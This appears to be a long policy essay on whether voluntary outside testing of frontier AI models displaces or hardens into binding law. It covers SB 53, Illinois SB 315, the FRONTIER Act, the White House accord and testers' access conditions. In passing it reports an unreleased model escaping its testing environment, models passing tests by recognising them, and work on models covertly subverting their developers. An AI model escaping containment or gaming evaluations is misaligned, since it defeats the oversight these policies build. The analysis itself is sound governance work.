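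Preferences about who should govern AI vary by country. In a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority. But respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

In the same experiment, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology firms wasn't significantly related to support. This suggests that if a tester's name only makes people think better of a developer, support for a law may not change much. Support is more likely to fall if clean test results lead people to conclude that AI itself isn't very dangerous. These are correlations, so they can't show whether changing someone's views would change their support for regulation.

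High support for binding rules in polls doesn't rule out that voluntary testing makes those rules less likely. Support might have been higher without voluntary testing, and voters who prefer required review may not care enough to vote on the issue. Lawmakers also have limited time and can easily put off a problem that seems half solved. But the polls count against the simplest version of the argument, that the public stops wanting a law once it hears that outsiders test AI models.

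### A certified factory in Karachi

Private inspection has a long record in other industries, including some failures much worse than a misleading system card. On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because exits were locked and windows were barred. About three weeks earlier, RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. A local partner had carried out the inspection for RINA. The factory's main customer was KiK, a German discount clothing chain.

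A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. The verdict changes who was to blame for the fire, but the certificate was supposed to mean that workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause.

The case shows how a certificate can reassure a distant buyer who never sees the building. It is weaker evidence that certification displaces binding rules, because Pakistan already had laws on fire exits but lacked inspectors who enforced them. Private certification may have made that absence easier to tolerate, since foreign buyers could point to a document from a European company, but nobody can say whether the state would have inspected the factory without the certificate. People also remember this certificate because of the fire, and don't hear about inspections that got an exit unlocked.

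AI testing compares well with factory inspection in one respect and badly in two. A factory can pass SA8000, whereas the leading AI testers decline to say that a model is safe. But a competent inspector can find a locked door in an hour, so the failure in Karachi was one of diligence or honesty. AI testers may be diligent and honest and still miss a dangerous ability, because nobody yet knows how to look for it reliably. Factory inspectors also usually work to a public written standard, so after the fire people could compare the building with the certificate. If a tested model caused a disaster, it would be harder to establish what the tester should have found.

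### Effort and the burden of proof

A ControlAI adviser's essay attacking AI evaluations gives the fullest account of the other two ways testing could displace binding rules. It starts from a document in which Apollo Research explains how its work is supposed to make AI safer. The document's first two assumptions are that regulations require independent audits and that they require action when the results are worrying. The adviser replies that no such regulation exists. Testing is therefore useful only if other people get such regulations passed, and the adviser thinks it has drawn attention and money away from those people.

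The adviser thinks developers should bear the burden of proof because leading AI experts warned in 2023 of the risk of human extinction from AI. These experts disagree about most other questions, including how likely extinction is and when the most dangerous systems might arrive. In the adviser's view, reasonable disagreement about whether a research programme might kill everyone is enough to justify stopping it.

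The essay ends with a call for people who fund or work on evaluations to reconsider, and it suggests ControlAI's own campaign as an alternative. The adviser so has an interest in where the money goes, although anyone who believed the argument would want to work for such a campaign.

Several readers commented on the essay that relevant laws already exist, including the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. One added that evaluators had often helped to get these laws passed and taken seriously. Another described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which legislators find it hard to pass a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details of carrying it out. Legislators could instead create a powerful agency to work out those details, this reader said, but that takes more political will, and the agency may get bogged down. A third reader thought that existing testers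 make a law easier to write, because it only has to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. Others couldn't see how testing stops anyone from campaigning for binding rules.

Some readers were more sympathetic. One thought the essay overstated its case but added that telling people who don't follow AI "this model can't cause that catastrophe yet" may leave them complacent, even when it is true, and that they might later wish someone had pressed them to take the subject more seriously.

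Some laws now exist, but testing has been useful even without a legal duty to act on it, because developers have voluntarily fixed flaws that the British and American institutes found. However, no public record shows an outside tester's finding stopping a release. If testers are to have that power, it has to come from something other than testing.

The claim about diverted effort is plausible but unproven. METR's $71 million in new commitments would pay for a lot of campaigning. But American law limits how much charities may lobby, and a donor who likes technical research may not want to pay for politics. An engineer who is good at building hacking tests may also be a mediocre lobbyist. To establish the claim, the adviser would need to show that a substantial share of the donors and staff would otherwise have worked for legislation, and the essay doesn't estimate that share.

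A stronger version of the claim is that voluntary testing makes testers more cautious in public, which deprives campaigns for a law of testimony that money can't easily replace. Testers know more about the weaknesses of unreleased models than almost anyone outside the developers, so legislators would learn a lot from them. But some testers told Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan that they are careful about what they say so that developers will let them test again. On the other hand, testers would know much less if they had never been allowed to test.

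Where no law regulates AI, the public bears the burden of proof by default, with or without testers. One reader compared this with medicines in the United States, where people could once sell whatever they wanted. The government built up its powers over several decades, and in 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The reader attributed the 1962 requirement partly to public outcry over a disaster and partly to the earlier rules it built on.

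The history partly supports both sides. Weak rules didn't prevent a strong one and may have helped bring it about. But if it took a disaster to shift the burden fully, supporters of AI testing can't assume that better methods alone will do so.

The way testers phrase their conclusions could still make it seem more natural to release models by default when results are unclear. For example, Apollo's comparison of GPT-5.5 with earlier models reassures only someone who already accepts those models. But testing can also support the opposite default. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it "cannot rule out" a critical level of cyber capability. Under such a rule, a short, inconclusive test counts against the developer. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on the rule for unclear results.

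### Voluntary testing as a substitute for state law

The most direct evidence that voluntary testing displaces binding rules would be a developer or official citing it as a reason not to have a law. OpenAI came close to this in March 2025, when it sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*, the company suggested that developers who worked with the federal AI Safety Institute "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" could receive liability protections, including "pre-emption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

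Insurance Journal (2025) summarised OpenAI's proposal as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. OpenAI based its case more on competition than on safety. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's argument that a "voluntary partnership" with the government would keep China from benefiting while American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". OpenAI didn't claim that testing had made the laws unnecessary. But if the government had accepted the offer, a developer could have escaped binding state rules by joining a testing arrangement it was free to decline.

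In August 2025 OpenAI made a similar request to California, whose legislature was considering a frontier AI safety bill, SB 53. Its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* recommended that the state treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2025) presented this as a way for California to complement federal and global safety work.

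The two alternatives were far from equal. The EU's Code sets out in some detail what developers should do, including how long most evaluations should take. The developer and CAISI decide what goes into their agreement, and the public may never see it. A state that accepted such an agreement would have let privately negotiated terms replace a published rule.

Companies in older voluntary programmes may have hoped for a similar reward, though a much smaller one than an exemption from state law would be. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied an American programme to cut toxic pollution, discuss the possibility that firms join to face fewer inspections and enforcement actions.

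These proposals show that at least one leading developer tried to use voluntary testing as a substitute for binding rules, but not that the attempt worked. California passed SB 53 over OpenAI's opposition a few weeks after the letter. The episode is therefore better evidence for the critics' claim that developers want voluntary testing to replace binding rules than for their claim that it makes lawmakers less likely to pass them.

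OpenAI has since moved some way in the other direction. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* called for federal legislation that would build on the state laws already in force, with a stronger CAISI at the centre of government-led testing. The company still wants a single national regime, which would probably spare it some state rules. But it now describes CAISI's testing as part of a law, whereas in 2025 it offered to cooperate with CAISI in exchange for relief from legislation.

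On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover the monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and to include stronger cybersecurity rules. The request came a month after one of OpenAI's unreleased models got out of its testing environment. OpenAI's voluntary testing agreement with the US institute began in August 2024 and was in place both when the company asked for relief from state rules and when it asked for stricter ones, so the agreement alone can't explain either position.

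## Whether voluntary testing turns into law

Supporters of voluntary testing think it makes legislation more likely, not less likely as critics claim. They argue that legislators seldom invent safety practices, so somebody has to show that a practice is feasible before a law can require it. If voluntary practices do become legal duties, a process called hardening, then a short test of a borrowed checkpoint could be worth running for the sake of the later rule, even if it found very little.

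### How a practice could harden

Developers can't obey a law that requires outside testers if there are none to hire. Illinois's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire auditors with "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Very few organisations could have met this condition before the pilots of 2023, and many that can meet it now learned the work on models that developers voluntarily gave them access to. The European Union's Code of Practice excuses a developer that searched for a qualified outside evaluator and couldn't find one, but this excuse becomes harder to use as more teams learn to do the testing.

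Written methods help in a similar way, because laws about fast-moving technology often refer to outside standards. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The EU's Code calls for developers to give testers "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these meanings to their three access levels, from black-box to white-box. On that reading, a developer that voluntarily gives testers deeper access may raise the standard the Code sets for its competitors.

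Voluntary tests also replace guesses about the burden of testing with experience. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that when one company commits to a measure, it becomes harder for others to call the measure impractical or premature. For example, a developer will struggle to convince a legislature that letting outsiders work in its offices would expose its secrets if a competitor already does so.

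Developers that already pay for testing may want a law that makes their rivals pay for it too. DuPont gained in a similar way from a stricter ozone treaty. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315 while trade groups criticised it. In June 2026 OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the blueprint's approach as "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

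This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on good motives or good tests. A developer that invited testers purely for publicity would still have trained them, helped them work out a method and shown what testing costs. The law could last for decades, much longer than any false legitimacy, which might fade within a few months.

If laws do get made this way, their texts should contain duties that resemble what developers were already doing.

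### What each law requires

A law can require that outsiders test a model or that they audit the company developing it. An audit usually checks whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework, the document in which it explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

Of the four texts below, only the EU's Code requires companies to have outsiders test their models. Appendix 3.5, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, says companies must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company can skip the outside test if the new model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty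 when judging whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is voluntary, but it supports the EU's AI Act, which has placed binding duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it meets those duties by signing the Code or in some other way. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act and has been able to fine these companies since August 2026.

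California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

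New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows the same template as California's law, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither state requires an independent audit.

Illinois does. From 1 January 2028, a developer above the same thresholds for computing power and revenue must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks and reports. The statute regulates this relationship more closely than most voluntary testing agreements do:

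- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.
- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises.
- The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, describe any important deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
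- The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the audit requirement, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The auditor cannot block a model's release.

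The audit duty doesn't require anyone to test a model. An auditor could meet it by checking documents, decisions and internal controls. But the headline of the Washington Examiner's report on the signing, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, suggests that outsiders will examine the models themselves. If customers read the first audit reports the same way, a binding law will also have created false legitimacy.

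SB 315 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could reduce false legitimacy, since a developer that described a three-day test as proof that a model posed no catastrophic risk might break the rule. But developers could probably still name their testers accurately and let readers draw their own conclusions.

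The computing threshold could become a large gap, because a developer that reached the frontier with less computing power would not have to hire an auditor. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

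The most demanding American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two levels of outside scrutiny in the bill. Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation.

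This verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, not just whether it kept its promises. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Developers could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for violating an order.

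The bill would therefore let the Secretary stop a release based on an outsider's finding.

The verifier's ordinary task looks harder, because the verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and leading testers currently decline to call any model safe. A favourable opinion from a federally licensed body would probably impress customers more than METR's name in a system card does, even if it rested on the same uncertain science. The bill prohibits material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports, but this would not prevent honest mistakes.

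An earlier draft from some of the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, came out in June. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, it would have given CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year. It would not have given any agency the power to veto releases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a voluntary federal testing programme among the draft's provisions, so the draft would have made CAISI permanent without making its tests mandatory.

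The White House has preferred an agreement without legal force. Six developers signed the accord on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence"; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump compared the document to a constitution. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he also called it "morally binding", but that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

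The deadlines are in an odd order, because the companies will choose their external auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors might check. By the end of December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. The minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January, as Stan reports.

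The accord may still become binding. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Duball, however, described the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump still opposed while Congress was deadlocked.

### The developers' own standards body

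In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to vet frontier models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that the body could also slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis based the proposal on FINRA, the private regulator that most American brokers must join by law and that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body.

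By September, the plan no longer included a role for the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies first wanted federal oversight but then planned their own body. It would open in late 2026 or early 2027 and operate without government supervision, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

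The same site reported that the new authority would support outside testing before release, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, and set the qualifications for auditing models and developers. Its planners were still discussing whether the authority should test models itself, as CAISI does now.

Other developers may not join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg publicly promoted the accord. A company can have good reasons to support one plan and not the other, but one would also expect this pattern from a company that accepts voluntary measures as long as nobody else writes the standards.

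Comparing the planned authority to FINRA makes it look stronger than it would be, because it would lack FINRA's legally required membership and public supervisor. Steele (2026) argues from financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organisations can do a narrow job but can't replace public oversight. The planned authority could still write useful standards, and a legislature could later make them compulsory.

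The table summarises what each text requires or proposes.

| Text | Outside tests of models | Outside audit of the company | Start | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | required, with two exceptions | not covered by this appendix | August 2025 | voluntary to sign, but supports a binding law |
| California SB 53 | disclosure only | no | January 2026 | yes |
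| New York RAISE Act | disclosure only | no | January 2027 | enacted, not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | disclosure only | every year | January 2028 for the audit | enacted, audit duty not yet in force |
| FRONTIER Act | left to the verifier | every year, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | none | no, a bill in committee |
| White House accord | auditors assess whether systems work as intended | scope unsettled | auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | no |
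| Developers' standards body | planned support for tests before release | would set auditors' qualifications | late 2026 or early 2027 | no |

### What voluntary practice caused

Voluntary practice has clearly shaped the American laws, but mostly their rules about documents. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and SB 53 then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. In the law's opening findings, California's legislature noted that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. SB 315 requires developers to publish a report on each model, and explicitly allows them to do so by including the information in a system card.

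This is very direct evidence that voluntary practice can become law. Developers are now legally required to produce their paperwork, but the law requires them only to describe outside testing.

The Illinois audit requirement has a different history. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to undergo annual independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 California legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois then enacted one in 2026. Another Illinois bill from the same session, *HB4705*, also provided for third-party audits of large developers.

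Legislators were therefore already trying to require audits before any developer had a settled practice of annual compliance audits for them to copy. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in SB 315 comes from accountancy, so finance is a more likely model for this clause than METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

Voluntary testing may still have made the clause easier to pass. METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports between the California and Illinois votes, and this showed that outsiders could check a developer's documents without serious problems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support probably helped too. But SB 315 has no recitals explaining why the legislature acted, and the developers' support could have had other causes. For example, both would have preferred a few similar state laws to fifty different ones.

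The EU's Code fits the hardening account better. In Seoul, companies promised to consider external evaluations as appropriate. A year later, the Code made outside evaluation a firm commitment for its signatories, with details about access and time that resemble what testers had been asking for. However, the Code's drafters were also working under the AI Act, which already required companies to evaluate their most capable models.

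Incidents are a strong rival explanation for the American proposals of summer and autumn 2026. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, said that "just this week" an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The June draft gave no agency a veto, while the July bill included emergency orders. The timing suggests that the incident may have influenced this change, but the sponsors had also spent weeks collecting comments on the draft, and critics may have asked for stronger powers.

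The incident can't explain Illinois's audit requirement, because Cooley published its analysis of SB 315 on 7 July, before Houchin's remark. Illinois seems to have acted mainly because other states had provided a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, then adds the audit.

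Public opinion and elections help explain the accord. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The companies signed five weeks before the midterm elections, when data centres were already causing trouble for Republican candidates. A White House that wanted to appear to be acting on AI had reasons to hold the ceremony even if METR had never tested a model.

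Voluntary practice therefore seems to have influenced the content of the rules more than their timing. When politicians decided to act, they could write existing frameworks, system cards and outside assessors into legislation. This helped, because a legislature in a hurry might otherwise have written something unworkable or nothing at all. But it is weaker evidence that more voluntary testing will by itself persuade lawmakers to require it.

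### When a law copies a weak practice

The wording that legislators copy from voluntary commitments may be weak. The embedded-assessment paper by Charnock and colleagues collects three developers' promises about outside tests. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations "by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind uses external evaluations "as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it is hard to imagine a release that would break any of these promises.

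Such wording is defensible, because few testers existed when developers wrote these frameworks, and a promise to have every model tested for every risk might have been impossible to keep. But it becomes a problem when a law requires a company to follow its own framework without specifying how strict the framework must be.

In a hypothetical case under SB 315, one company promises in its framework to give outside testers 20 business days with every new frontier model, and another promises outside tests "as appropriate". Both give a tester three days and then release their models. The auditor has to report that the first company deviated from its framework, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. The second company has complied, although its model had the same test. A lawyer would probably advise the first company to rewrite its promise, which SB 315 allows if the company publishes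 the change and a justification within 30 days.

Stelling and colleagues show how much room this leaves. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment from any of the frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores weren't simply due to a lack of known methods.

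The researchers scored what the frameworks contain, and some companies may do more than they promise. But an auditor checking compliance can't fault a company for not doing something it never promised. The study also found that some frameworks had weakened over time without clear justification. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together. Even a clear promise may be hard to enforce, because it isn't settled what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

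The legal texts avoid this problem to different degrees. California and New York largely wrote existing discretion into law, since a developer must describe its use of outside testers but can decide how much to use them. Illinois kept that wording and added an independent auditor whose report the public can read. The audit should at least expose false claims of compliance, and it may embarrass a developer whose framework is full of empty promises.

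The EU's Code went further than the practice it drew on. It requires signatories to have outside tests unless an exception applies, while the company frameworks promised them only when the company saw fit. The Code also sets a benchmark of 20 business days for testing, which no documented testing window had clearly met. But it still describes the access testers should get as "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues link current best practice to the least demanding of the three meanings of that word, and a company could argue that black-box access satisfies it.

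The FRONTIER Act deals with weak frameworks most directly. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for them, and the licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. In the invented example, the second company could get into trouble for its three-day test if officials had ruled out the phrase "as appropriate" or if the verifier found the testing inadequate.

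The bill combines that protection with a ban on new state duties covering frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. If Congress passed the bill as written, developers would probably face stricter rules than they do now. But if lobbyists got the verifiers removed and kept the ban, the country could be left with one modest audit requirement that no state could strengthen.

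Weak practice could also enter the law through the standards that statutes refer to. SB 315 requires frameworks to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and it requires auditors to follow best practices. If three developers create a body that defines those practices and decides who is qualified to audit, they may shape their own legal duties. Illinois keeps some control because its attorney general can sue a company that fails to get a genuine independent audit.

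Legislators can revise a weak law, and the Illinois act provides for regular review. By 1 January 2029, and every year after, a state agency must report on frontier safety and recommend any changes to the act. The first report is due a year after the audit duty begins, so it could draw on the first audits. Until then, Illinois will rely on frameworks that developers wrote for themselves.

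## What a campaign for testing access should ask for

Laws take years, and an advocacy group can put pressure on developers in the meantime. Its broad options are to demand outside testing on whatever terms developers offer, to demand it on specified conditions, or to leave voluntary testing alone and campaign only for a law, as the ControlAI adviser would prefer.

### When the demand is worth making

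A simple way to judge a demand for testing is to compare the good and harm it would do. Let D be the harm avoided because developers fix what testers find, and F the harm from misplaced trust in tested models. Let L be the value of a binding law, and p the change the campaign makes to that law's chance of passing. The demand is worth making if D + pL > F.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that D = 2, F = 3 and L = 100. If the campaign has no effect on the law, the demand does slightly more harm than good. It does more good than harm only if 2 + 100p is more than 3, so p has to exceed one percentage point. In general, p has to exceed (F − D) / L.

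| Effect on the law's chance of passing | Net value of the demand |
|---|---|
| up 5 points | +4 |
| up 1 point | 0 |
| none | −1 |
| down 1 point | −2 |
| down 5 points | −6 |

Hardening makes p positive and displacement makes it negative. Because the law is worth so much in this example, one percentage point in its chance of passing matters as much as the difference between D and F. Even if testing created no misplaced trust, the demand would be a mistake if it lowered that chance by more than two points.

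Nobody can measure p to within a point, so the test won't settle the question for a real group. But it does show that the group needs to think hardest about which law it wants. If voluntary action helps laws that copy it and hurts laws that go much further, p may be positive for a group that wants compulsory outside testing and negative for one that wants a ban.

The test leaves out several things, including what else the group could do with its money and volunteers. If the same effort spent on lobbying would raise the law's chance of passing by two points, the demand is the better choice only if it is worth more than 2, which requires p to exceed three points.

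The test also treats L as fixed, although voluntary practice seems to have shaped the content of AI laws more than their timing. Suppose the law has a 50% chance of passing, and legislators copy the wording of a weak demand, which cuts the law's value from 100 to 90. The expected loss is 5, as much as D and F combined. A campaign should therefore word its demand as if a legislature might copy it.

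Finally, if a developer refuses access, testing can't lead to fixes or misplaced trust, but campaigners may be able to cite the refusal as a reason to require access by law.

### Two wordings of the same demand

"Let an outside organisation test each model before release" is short enough for a placard. The trouble is how easily a developer can comply.

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, it gives a small consultancy API access to a month-old checkpoint, with the usual refusals switched on. The consultants spend ten hours asking the model questions and email a confidential memo on Friday evening. Nobody at the developer reads it before the launch. On Monday the system card names the consultancy under "external testing".

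The developer has met the demand in full. Nobody acted on the memo, so D is zero, but F is not, because readers now have a tester's name to trust. The campaign has made things slightly worse, though its organisers may well announce a victory.

The wording leaves other gaps. The meaning of "each model" depends on what counts as a new frontier model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). "Test" is equally vague, since OpenAI counts reviews of its own methods among its outside collaborations.

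The leading developers also usually meet this demand already. Even without a campaign, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had someone test most of their recent flagship models, so a group that wins this promise from them has probably gained nothing. The promise could matter more at a company that doesn't invite testers.

A more careful demand might read like this:

> Before members of the public can use a new frontier model, the developer will give an independent tester at least 20 business days with a near-final checkpoint. The tester will get a version without refusals, the model's chain of thought and the developer's own test results. The tester may publish its findings and describe the access it had. The developer will publish a response to every adverse finding within 30 days. If the developer mentions the test in its publicity, it will also state how long the test lasted and quote the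 tester's main conclusion.

Each of these terms deals with a different way in which people come to trust a release too much.

The fixed testing window keeps a tester from finding no problems only because time ran out. It is probably the hardest term to win. The window lasts twenty business days, or four weeks, and a developer that can't run its own final checks at the same time may see a competitor launch first. A promise that binds several developers at once would put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

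The access terms make it less likely that a model passes because it refused to answer or recognised the test. They create security risks, but OpenAI has already given testers access to versions of GPT-5.5 that refuse less, so at least one developer accepts part of these terms.

When testers have the right to publish, readers can learn something from their silence. Developers who grant this right risk embarrassment and the loss of some secrets. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team in October 2026 but kept the right to redact.

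The duty to respond corrects the assumption that a developer has fixed whatever the testers found, which the public record seldom confirms. Developers will object that a published response can help attackers and may be used against them in court. A campaign can meet the first objection by letting developers delay their response on security flaws they haven't yet fixed. The second is harder to meet, because the duty is partly meant to create a record that people can hold against the company.

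The limit on publicity helps readers who would otherwise see only a tester's name. It burdens a developer very little unless the developer hoped to gain more credit than the test deserved. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote in a technical report that third-party assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims", so developers expect testing to affect what people believe. It is reasonable to ask them to describe the test accurately in return. Testers can press for this too. Apollo Research, for example, has a rule against accepting work that would lead to its research being misrepresented.

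### The minimum conditions in the evaluators' letter

Six days after Dario Amodei promised to embed outside testers at Anthropic, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls on all frontier developers to embed testers, on at least five conditions. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, in a personal capacity, but their employers would benefit from the change.

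| Condition | False impression it prevents | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testers are independent and control their own text | A friendly tester's benefit of the doubt looks like a finding | It can't use a business partner as its tester |
| Several organisations take part and may disagree in public | One tester's blind spot looks like a clean result | It has more outsiders to vet and support |
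| Testers publish their methods, access, findings and evidence, with limited redactions | A small or heavily censored test looks thorough | Bad news and some confidential details come out |
| The developer can't retaliate | A cautiously worded report looks like good news | It loses a means of pressure |
| Testers get the same access as highly privileged employees | A tour of what the developer chose to show looks like an inspection | It exposes trade secrets and unflattering records |

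The condition on retaliation is that testers should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and should know that their funding will continue after an unflattering report. Developers could still retaliate quietly by not inviting a tester back. A law requiring developers to have testers would help only if it also made it hard to replace a critical tester with a friendlier one.

Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign its November 2026 agreements. They are therefore a rough guide to what a leading developer will concede without a law. The agreements fall short on access, and Goodfire's may also fall short on independence, since the signatories want testers to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

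Developers have practical reasons to be reluctant about access, as well as concerns about their image. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that testers who work on site may accidentally see secrets, discover improprieties that create legal risks, and take up staff time. They suggest supervising testers, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would save time. None of these protections requires testers to soften their conclusions, and a campaign that offers them along with its demand gives developers fewer good reasons to refuse.

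The five conditions don't include a minimum length for testing, a duty to respond to findings or a limit on publicity. A developer could satisfy all five, ignore everything the testers wrote and put the testers' names in its launch announcement. The signatories acknowledge that their list isn't comprehensive, and a campaign that borrows it should add the missing terms.

The letter is better on displacement than most corporate promises. The AI Evaluator Forum wants conditions like these to become "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and presents embedding as a complement to broader oversight. A lobbyist can still cite the testers as a reason to delay a bill, but that position makes it awkward to claim that the testers agree.

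### Attaching a tester's name to a claim

Apollo Research proposed a different approach in the principles it published at the end of September 2026. Testers would verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report the result publicly. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and limits them to the risk that models covertly subvert their developers.

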